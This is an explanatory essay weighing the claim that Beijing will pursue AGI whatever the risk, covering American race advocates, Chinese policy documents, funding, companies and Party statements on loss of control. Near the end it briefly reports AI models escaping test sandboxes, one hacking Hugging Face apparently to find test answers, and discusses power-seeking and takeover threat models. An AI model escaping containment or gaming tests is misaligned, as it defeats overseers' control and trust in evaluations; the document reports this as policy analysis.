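# The claim that Beijing will pursue AGI whatever the risk

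## Who says Beijing will not hold back, and what they claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in every field. Several American companies are trying to build such systems, and since 2024 a number of technologists, executives and officials have argued that the United States must build them before China. Critics answer that people might lose the ability to direct, correct or stop systems this capable, whoever builds them, and that both countries should slow down. Advocates of racing usually reply that American restraint would only hand China the lead, because they assume Beijing will pursue AGI whatever the risk.

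That assumption packs together three premises, and a person can hold one of them without the others:

1. Beijing is trying to build AGI, or soon will be.
2. Danger will not slow it. Chinese leaders would press on even with good reason to think that the technology could escape their control or cause a catastrophe.
3. Beijing would not make an agreement to hold back, or would make one and break it.

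Each premise supports different American policy arguments. People who want a large federal AGI programme, or faster approval for data centres and power plants, rely on the premise that Beijing is racing to build AGI, because they argue that America must get there first. Opponents of American safety rules, or of a pause by American companies alone, also need Beijing to be indifferent to danger, because a China that slowed down of its own accord would not exploit American caution. To reject a joint pause as well, they need the premise about agreements. People can favour export controls, the US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, without any view on Chinese caution, simply because they fear what the Communist Party would do with AGI.

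The advocates do not all have the same technology in mind. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the term AGI imprecise and laden with science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would do far more than match people at most tasks. A government could invest heavily in AI for factories, hospitals and weapons without trying to build one, so the Chinese government's investment in AI does not by itself show that it has this aim.

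### Whether Beijing is in the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in Situational Awareness, an essay series published in June 2024. He wrote that Americans should expect extraordinary efforts to compete from the Chinese Communist Party once it "wakes up to AGI". He did not claim that Beijing was already racing. In his view, Chinese models were at best level with the second tier of American labs, and American companies had bet far more on scaling, or training ever larger models with ever more computing power.

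He also listed what would wake the Chinese government to AGI: early automation of software engineers, companies worth $10 trillion, computing clusters costing a trillion dollars, and a spreading consensus that AGI was near. At least the first had happened by January 2026, when AI was doing 90 percent of the programming behind Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Because his conditions have been partly met, the Chinese government's actions since then are a fair test of his forecast.

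Most of Aschenbrenner's evidence concerns whether China could compete. Chinese factories could already make chips at the 7-nanometre level, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he put Huawei's Ascend 910B at only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip on performance per dollar. In a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, which matters because he expected power to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would. He thought security at American labs was so poor that China could steal their better algorithms, and if it stole a finished model, it would not need to train its own.

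These arguments all concern China's ability to build AGI, and he said much less about why it would want to. He expected that the same leaps in capability that alarmed Washington would alarm Beijing, and he compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared but was a serious rival a year and a half later. Google had an obvious reason to respond because its main business was under attack, but China's ruling party might see the same technology as a threat to itself.

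Aschenbrenner conceded that the Chinese government might prove incompetent, or might decide that AI endangered the Party and stifle it with regulation. "But I wouldn't count on it," he wrote. He concluded that "we need to operate under the assumption" of a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

This is a rule for planning under uncertainty, so it needs less evidence than a prediction. Preparing for a race that never comes would waste American effort, but Aschenbrenner thought that failing to prepare for a real one would put the survival of the free world at stake. The reasoning holds as long as preparing carries little risk, which by his own account it may not. He warned that in a neck-and-neck race the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly push through the most dangerous stage "no holds barred". If American preparations convince Beijing to start racing, following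 the rule helps create the race it was meant to guard against. His answer was a long lead, of two years if possible, which would leave time for caution. That works only if the other side cannot close the gap, and he had already explained in detail how it could.

Five months later, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a race to AGI without the earlier conditional. In the first recommendation of its annual report, it asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry its highest priority rating, DX, which moves a project's orders ahead of others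 in suppliers' queues. They defined AGI as systems that are as good as people across all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part of that definition is closer to superintelligence.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely disputed this the same month in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), arguing that the commission had not backed up the claim on which its main recommendation depended. The objection is strong, because the commission had asked for a crash programme to build AGI and so needed to show that the Chinese state was pursuing AGI too. Proof that China wants to lead the world in AI is easy to find and would justify a good deal of American spending on AI, but it does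 not show that China is pursuing AGI in particular.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and later Meta's AI chief, made a similar argument but focused less on AGI. In July 2023 he told a House armed services subcommittee that China was investing heavily in military AI and spending a larger share of its military budget on it than the United States was. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to President Trump, which opened with the line that America must win the AI war. Scale sold its services to the Pentagon, so Wang had a commercial interest in being believed. The larger problem with his argument is that an army's interest in drones, targeting and logistics is weak evidence of whether its government wants AGI.

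Yet Wang also co-wrote a direct attack on the commission's idea, *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would rest on the mistaken assumption that "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance". China would notice a huge secret computing project, since data centres are hard to hide, and would have two reasons to stop it. If the Americans succeeded, they could dominate China, and if they lost control of the AI, China would suffer along with everybody else. The paper expects threats and sabotage to follow. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, in which no state makes an all-out bid for superintelligence because its rivals would cripple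 the attempt.

The three authors still wanted the United States to compete hard, including in chips and military uses of AI. But their scheme depends on Beijing taking the danger of losing control of AI seriously, at least when the AI belongs to someone else, and on Beijing itself being deterrable. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing will pursue AGI whatever the risk.

### Whether danger would slow it

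Aschenbrenner raised Chinese recklessness only as a possibility. He wrote that if the Chinese were willing to be less cautious than the United States, they could move faster through the intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei came, in stages, to assert outright that the Chinese would be less cautious.

Amodei's essay of October 2024 proposed an "entente strategy", a name borrowed from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei argued that AI makes propaganda and surveillance easier, and that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives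 to avoid being overpowered. He made no claim there about how Beijing weighs the risk of an accident, and his plan doesn't depend on one. A perfectly careful Communist Party would worry him just as much, perhaps more, because it would be more likely to succeed.

In February 2025, Amodei gave an interview to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He discussed a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released, which had startled American investors and officials. He said he had heard people argue against American AI legislation because China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. "That argument is absolutely correct," he said, adding that the two countries were going to race by default.

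But he said the incentive to keep going held only "absent very strong evidence of danger". He thought a truly convincing demonstration that AI systems threatened civilisation might change that incentive, but that nobody had one yet. He considered the existing arguments good enough to worry him and to shape his company's research, but nowhere near good enough to make two competing superpowers give up the technology or pause. He told those who wanted a pause that their first task was to produce the evidence.

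The condition applied to both governments. Amodei was describing what any two hostile states would do with a technology of enormous economic and military value when neither could trust the other. On this account, Beijing would keep going for the same reasons as Washington, and might stop for the same reasons too. His only testimony about China in particular was second-hand. He understood that American officials had gone to talk to China about AI safety and had met with little interest. He hoped this would change, and noted that he had not been part of the delegation.

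On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of powerful AI. He argued that if every company in the democratic world stopped or slowed down, by mutual agreement or government order, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". Given the technology's value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a halt, he added, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop."

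The sentence about authoritarian countries has no exception for strong evidence of danger, and the claim is now about one kind of government. But Amodei had not entirely changed his mind. Earlier in the essay he allowed a decent chance that much more drastic action would one day be warranted, if stronger evidence of imminent danger appeared. Although generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, he also thought biological weapons might be one narrow area where the world could achieve restraint, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". So he does believe that danger can persuade Beijing to hold back when it is plain and threatens the regime as much as its rivals, but he doubts that loss of control will look like that in time.

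Amodei offers little evidence that Beijing would build a system it might be unable to control. He cited the Chinese government's surveillance of its citizens, its repression of the Uyghurs and its suspected use of TikTok for propaganda, which are good reasons to fear what the Party would do with powerful AI but don't show whether it would take that risk. In both 2025 and 2026, his argument that it would rests on the size of the prize. The essay applies the same argument to companies, since if one declines to build the technology, others will do so nearly as fast. Amodei runs one of those companies, and his conclusion suits a firm that means to keep building, although he also supports regulation and chip controls that much of his industry dislikes.

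### Whether it would keep an agreement

Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful", mainly because either side could gain so much by breaking out of it. Amodei was slightly more hopeful in his 2025 interview. He said American AI companies can trust one another's restraint to some extent because one law can bind them all, whereas no higher authority can bind the United States and China. He expected at most some treaties or aspirational goals that might make things 10 percent safer, and he wanted to "seize that 10%". When his interviewer brought up Chinese action on climate change, Amodei replied that, as he understood it, China had a mixed record on its climate commitments.

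Both men expect Beijing to come to terms after it has lost the race. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept American safety rules, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere and would share the peaceful benefits. The entente strategy ends similarly, with isolated adversaries deciding that they are better off giving up the contest. Both men object to an agreement between equals during the race because they think each side would be tempted to cheat.

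This helps explain why the two put so much weight on keeping China behind. In the 2025 interview, Amodei imagined the United States having a two-year lead and spending perhaps six months of it making its own systems safe. The 2026 essay similarly argues that denying chips to autocracies slows them without their consent and gives democracies time to be more careful. On this view, export controls serve the purpose of a treaty without requiring anyone to trust Beijing to comply. They also give Beijing a reason to regard American talk of safety as a cover for holding China down, a drawback that neither essay addresses.

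In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the greatest danger AI posed to the United States was China getting ahead, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. He went further on 8 September at a Breitbart News event in Washington, where he said there would be no tomorrow for the United States if China won the AI race. He said even the vast American defence budget could not protect the country, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled far ahead in AI. These remarks come from *貝森特︰若AI競賽輸中國 無明天可言* (魏, 2026), a Chinese-language report in Taiwan's Liberty Times that drew on Bloomberg.

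Bessent was apparently arguing against Americans who were fighting the construction of large data centres near their homes. For that he needed only the premise that China is in the race and could win it, not a claim about how Chinese leaders would respond to danger or to an American offer of mutual restraint. Two months later, he was preparing to travel to China for President Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a new dialogue on "superintelligence", to be held in Shenzhen, in which the two governments would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent said the competition would go on, but the two countries had to work together to reduce the risks.

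## Whether China's government is trying to build AGI

People who say that Beijing is racing to AGI may mean that it wants to lead the world in AI, that it wants AGI in particular, or that it is running a state crash programme to get AGI first. Few dispute that it wants to lead. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. There is much less evidence of a crash programme, and most of the disagreement is about whether the government wants AGI at all. The answer also depends on who counts as "Beijing", because Party leaders, the ministries and provinces that spend public money, and the companies that train the models have said and done different things.

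The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks instead of one, which makes it harder to tell whether the government is trying to build AGI. In early 2025 ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. The believer points out that the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* in spring 2023, when ChatGPT had made AGI a constant topic. The sceptic answers that a *People's Daily* article a couple of months later explained the phrase as AI that can do several kinds of task, and said it was at an early stage. Party media usually clarify big announcements in this way, so the article is good evidence of what the Politburo meant in 2023.

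### What the leadership has ordered

The government's fullest instructions on AI are in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus opinions, which was sent to every ministry and province that August. Its main targets are for adoption. Smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy". The State Council wanted AI in factories, farms, hospitals, schools and government offices. It also asked for new model architectures, better chips and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. All of these would help anyone trying to build AGI, but the State Council set no target or date for AGI itself.

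*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, treats the same opinions as part of a drive for AGI. On this account, Beijing is pursuing deployment for growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research for a path to AGI that China would control. A push for adoption doesn't prove indifference to AGI, since a government can want both.

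But the Jamestown Foundation often infers AGI ambitions from vaguer evidence. In a 2018 speech to the Politburo, Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore the uncharted zones of AI. Jamestown calls the speech a blueprint that presupposed AGI ambitions, while conceding that Xi did not use the term. It cites the chief executive of Alibaba, a private company, as evidence of the Party-state's beliefs. It also describes the AI Plus targets as a benchmark for "applied AGI", a label loose enough to fit almost any ambitious AI policy.

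Beijing became more explicit in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, presented in March 2026. The government undertook to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", according to the English wording in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. Because this wording comes from a state agency, it is harder to argue that the phrase means only general-purpose AI. In *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the consultancy Trivium China says it considers this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

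The reference takes up less than half a sentence in a plan of about 140 pages. Trivium China reads the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing either doubts that scaling up current models is the only route to more general AI or is reluctant to tie national strategy to a contested idea. The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concludes that the government is still more interested in near-term applications, and notes that much of the plan's wording on AI repeats AI Plus almost verbatim. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant argued that even a brief mention will commit state resources, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the plan's priorities. That may be right, although it is hard to assess officials on a goal as vague as "explore".

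The passages on technological self-reliance use far more urgent language. In them the government calls for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and other fields where China depends on foreign suppliers, but it does not list AGI. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati expected the planners to bet heavily on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces.

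The leadership may also want a different kind of AGI from the one American companies have in mind. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Beijing resists a version in which models train themselves and produce a superintelligence beyond human control. Beijing could still want very capable, general AI.

### Where public money has gone

Some ministries and provinces have funded AGI research under that name for years. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the ministries of science and education backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers work on agents with human-like cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan and co-hosted a contest that drew more than 300 teams. Shanghai started its own programme in April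 2025. The Jamestown Foundation collected these examples, and they are the strongest part of its case because they show officials spending money on AGI and not just talking about it.

The Chinese government's AGI funding and projects look small beside American ones. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry made AGI a theme of a funding round. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, the projects the ministry described aimed at data centres of 1,024 AI chips by 2025. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000. The ministry put AGI in the same group as humanoid robots and the metaverse.

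In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China made a larger commitment, promising 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. This pledge, which proponents of the claim emphasize, averages about $28 billion a year, well below the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, the American data-centre project. The bank's money is also for robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-flying aircraft.

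CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for evidence of AGI work in scientific papers instead of budgets. For a study published in July 2023, its researchers listed a dozen topics that they regarded as steps towards AGI, including reasoning, memory, robotics and brain-like chips. They searched for papers on these topics by scientists in China from 2018 to 2022, and experts narrowed the results to 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Five institutions in Beijing accounted for about 70 percent of the papers. The researchers concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine.

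The study shows that many capable Chinese scientists work on these problems. It can't show how much of Chinese AI research is aimed at AGI, because the team excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, surveillance and other routine applications. CSET itself says the collection does not represent the field. Many of the chosen topics, such as machine vision, are also useful for purposes well short of AGI.

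In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, CSET found that the Chinese government and leading scientists back several routes to general AI besides language models. The five-year plan lists a brain-inspired general intelligence system among its goals for brain science. This weakens one sceptical argument, since a government backing such methods might pursue AGI without the giant clusters that American labs rely on. But the evidence fits a long research programme better than a rush to build AGI.

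Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made the firmest case that China is not racing to build AGI in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably inadequate. They also wrote that top leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project. In their view, the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation. The claim that only American companies are racing is harder to defend, because several Chinese companies say openly that they are in the race too.

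### What the companies want

Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, named AGI as his company's ultimate goal in early 2025 and gave a commercial reason. He expected AGI to match more than 80 percent of human capabilities, and since wages make up half of world output, he thought it would create the world's largest industry. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

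The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate cites Robin Li, the head of Baidu, who said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. But the ambitious companies have since become bolder. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported in June that Chinese developers were pursuing AI that improves itself. By November Zhipu, also called Z.ai, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that surveys Chinese views. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu seems to believe in both.

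Zhipu's aim is close to the kind of AI that, by Chatham House's account, Beijing resists, so the companies' ambitions are poor evidence of what the leadership wants. But if Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and the government lets them, a pause by American companies alone would help them catch up, whether or not the government ordered the work. Race advocates could base their case on this more modest claim, which has good evidence behind it. They would then have to argue that the Party will keep letting the companies do this, though it has reined in its technology companies before.

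### What strong models show

In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Chen and Soni reported for Reuters that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called GLM-5.2 "just a tick below" Anthropic's Opus 4.8 while arguing against anything that would slow American companies down. K3 performed well enough that Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described US labs as facing a rival with prices well below their own.

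Estimates of the remaining gap depend on the test. In late July, Fortune (2026) put a model from the delivery company Meituan level with OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February, a lag of about five months. In September, Anthropic's security testers, quoted by Willison (2026), gave several models 100 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 percent of trials and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 percent, while the older GLM-5.2 never did.

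A contributor to The Wire China responded to the Chinese models K3 and GLM-5.2 by arguing that analysts had taken Beijing's focus on deploying AI for growth as a sign that the country was "not AGI-pilled", and so had wrongly concluded that its labs were not aiming at the frontier. The contributor is right about the labs. But capable Chinese companies can build strong models without the state having decided to race.

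The companies had ample reason to build these models without any such decision. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and Fortune (2026) reports that it raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of over $20 billion. DeepSeek's money comes from its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer. State-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, but the company already had AGI as its goal.

Those valuations also make the sceptic's argument that Chinese investors lack enthusiasm out of date. In early 2025, ChinaTalk wrote that, leaving aside DeepSeek, no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. By mid-July 2026, Z.ai's market value had at times exceeded $127 billion, although its shares then fell 40 percent in two days when K3 came out.

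### Whether low spending reflects a lack of will

American companies still spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones. Alibaba's 2025 plan came to about $17.5 billion a year over three years, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire calculated that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as their Chinese competitors. He cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine to one by 2027.

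McGuire's main explanation is that Chinese companies can't get enough chips to fill bigger data centres. He estimated that even if Huawei made far more chips than most analysts expected, it would produce only 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He was arguing for keeping export controls, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reached a similar figure in 2026 with its own model of Huawei's supplies. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips that year, equal on paper to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or just under 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects Nvidia to make. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its share could stay around 1 percent through 2028.

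These figures compare two companies, not two countries. Chinese developers also rent American chips abroad and use Nvidia chips they already own. Still, the chip shortage is severe enough that low spending is a poor measure of how much Chinese companies want AGI. They might well spend several times as much if they could buy the hardware.

The chip shortage is a weaker excuse for the state. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small clusters, many of them underused. A government determined to get AGI first could gather them in one place. Huawei's output for 2026 has, on paper, about three times the processing power of the largest data centre operating when McGuire wrote. The real total would be lower, because half of those chips are designed for running models rather than training them, and Huawei's software is much less mature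 than Nvidia's. Beijing could still have tried to concentrate its chips, but there is no public sign that it has.

Beijing has also passed up some chances to buy better chips. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. McGuire thought that China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But in July 2026 the host of *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk staff discussion, still described Beijing as unwilling to buy the American chips on offer, because it preferred to build up its own industry and was prepared to make Alibaba and ByteDance wait. This looks less like bargaining the longer it lasts. A government that expected AGI within a few years and meant to reach it first would be unlikely to accept the delay.

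### Whether Beijing has woken up

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that China would make extraordinary efforts once its leaders recognized the importance of AGI. They have since put it in the five-year plan, and in July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and gave his most substantial speech on AI so far. But ChinaTalk's staff thought the speech treated AI as a "normal technology", similar to the internet, that a country should spread as widely as possible while keeping it secure. In September, VandeHei (2026) found in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials were intent on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this choice to both the limits on Chinese industry and the government's priorities, which seems right, since neither would explain it alone.

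ChinaTalk awarded its 2025 debate to the sceptic, but said it would change its mind if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their tone in public. The tone has since changed a little, but resources have not visibly been centralised. In July 2026, three of the four people in ChinaTalk's discussion gave only a 15 percent chance to a scenario in which the state partly nationalises a leading lab. A secret programme is possible, but it would need the same scarce chips that the companies are competing for, and somebody would probably notice.

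Beijing now recognizes the importance of AI and has begun to take an interest in AGI, but it has not made the effort that Aschenbrenner forecast. That could change quickly. Trivium China points out that AI agents had been popular for only a few months when they appeared in the five-year plan. China is making an extraordinary effort on chips, which it would want for its factories and army even if it had no interest in AGI. The chips would also let it race to build AGI later if its leaders decided to.

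## Whether fear of losing control makes the Communist Party cautious

Even a government with enough chips to race for AGI might decide against it. Max Tegmark, a scientist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in advanced AI development, thinks China's rulers have good reason to hold back because they want to stay in charge. In November 2024 he told CNBC a story that he said came from Elon Musk. According to Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act* (2024), a repost of CNBC's report, Musk warned Chinese officials at a high-level meeting in early 2023 that if anyone built AGI, China "will not be controlled by the Communist Party, but by the super intelligence". The officials reacted strongly, and some had never thought about this possibility before. Within a month, Tegmark said, China brought out its first AI regulations.

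Musk told a similar story himself in July 2023, on a call with two members of Congress. The South China Morning Post dated his trip to the end of May, when he visited Tesla's factory in Shanghai and met senior officials. He thought the warning had resonated because "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," as the journalist Victor Tangermann quoted him. Both versions rely on Musk's own account of how persuasive he was. The reporter Anna Edgerton noted that he admitted on the same call to "some vested interests in China".

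The regulations are weak evidence that the warning worked. Matt Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that China introduced its first AI regulations in the year after September 2021, well before Musk's visit. Those covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The regulations Tegmark had in mind covered generative AI, but rules on what a chatbot may say would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

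The control argument, which does not depend on the anecdote, starts from the claim that the Communist Party puts keeping power above everything else. An AI that the Party could not control would threaten that power. According to the argument, Party leaders understand this, so they will hold back from building one. Tegmark thinks they would have this incentive even if the United States did not exist.

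### Whether AGI would threaten the Party or strengthen it

Few people dispute that the Party puts staying in power first. But falling behind the United States could also threaten its hold on power, by weakening the economy and the army or by leaving China dependent on a hostile country's technology. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

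The Party has prioritized each of these fears at different times. A 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, describes heavy investment and minimal regulation from 2017 to early 2020. The Party then reasserted control over technology companies until late 2022, and loosened its restrictions again to boost growth and catch up. The Carnegie researchers attribute these swings mainly to Beijing's confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy.

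The crackdown counts against the race advocates' argument, because a government willing to give up anything for technological power would not have spent more than two years reining in its most successful technology companies. But the Party relented when it felt weak, and it would feel weak again if China were losing a race to AGI. American efforts to keep China behind could therefore make the Party less cautious.

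AI also helps the Party keep power. *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) points out that AI helps platforms detect coded language and catch posts before they spread, and helps the state spot people trying to organise. Defenders of the control argument can reply that a surveillance tool is nothing like a superintelligence, but models improve gradually, and each new one would offer the Party a better tool before anyone could be sure it was dangerous. Fear would hold the Party back only if its leaders recognised the danger in time and gave up a real advantage.

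Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, told CNBC that she "would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" for fear of losing power. She said similar predictions about the internet had all proved false, and she expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it could do at home. But the internet had no goals of its own and could not outwit the censors. Schaefer assumes that restrictions on AGI would hold, which Tegmark doubts. Still, the control argument depends on what Party leaders believe, and they may well have drawn the same lesson from the internet as Schaefer.

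Party leaders may also trust their control over Chinese developers. Wang recalls that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for five years after criticising financial regulators. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they investigated Meta's acquisition of the company, which they eventually blocked. Party leaders have no such power over American companies. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times. If Party leaders think the danger comes mainly from American AI, fear gives them a reason to catch up.

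A company that obeys the Party can still build a model that does not stay within the limits set for it. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a sandbox, or closed testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

### What the Party has said

Some Chinese leaders heard about this danger from their own scientists. Wen Gao, who has led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 about an AGI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. He and his co-authors wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". By 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility.

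In July 2024 the Party leadership promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a major decision on economic and social policy, a document it issues about once every five years. Sheehan noted that the promise appeared alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content was covered in a separate section. He inferred that the leadership was thinking of large-scale threats to the public. But the official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international norms, and did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that worry Western researchers.

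In September 2024, regulators wrote in a safety framework prepared under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, that nobody could rule out a future AI that would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI brought risks China had never faced before, and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That September, the regulator added to its framework that an AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before seeking power. It also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on its website said was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

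At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that with AI advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the English text quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and it collected only statements that make China look cooperative. But Xi said more on the subject than that one line. In the longer passage translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control".

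China also used the conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier. Party writers present it as a response to poorer countries' demands for a share in AI and a say in its rules. They want it to help governments coordinate their AI development strategies, regulations and technical standards. The organisation could spread safety practices, but the tasks they describe do not include stopping a member from training a dangerous model.

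A week after Xi's speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published 钟言 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on who should take the blame if AI escaped control. It responded to an incident that month in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. The writer called loss of control a real risk and blamed the United States for paying too little attention to safety. But the writer thought the proper response was to develop AI while speeding up its governance, and certainly not to refuse to develop it.

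*Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), a long essay on how to govern AI, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Eleven days later, the journal's editors repeated the warning word for word on their website in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), so they evidently did not consider it a mistake.

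The essay did not call for a slowdown either. It argued for firm safety limits and continued human control, along with room for industry to experiment. The four-part programme that Xi set out in July, which the essay took as its guide, puts openness and innovation first and safety second.

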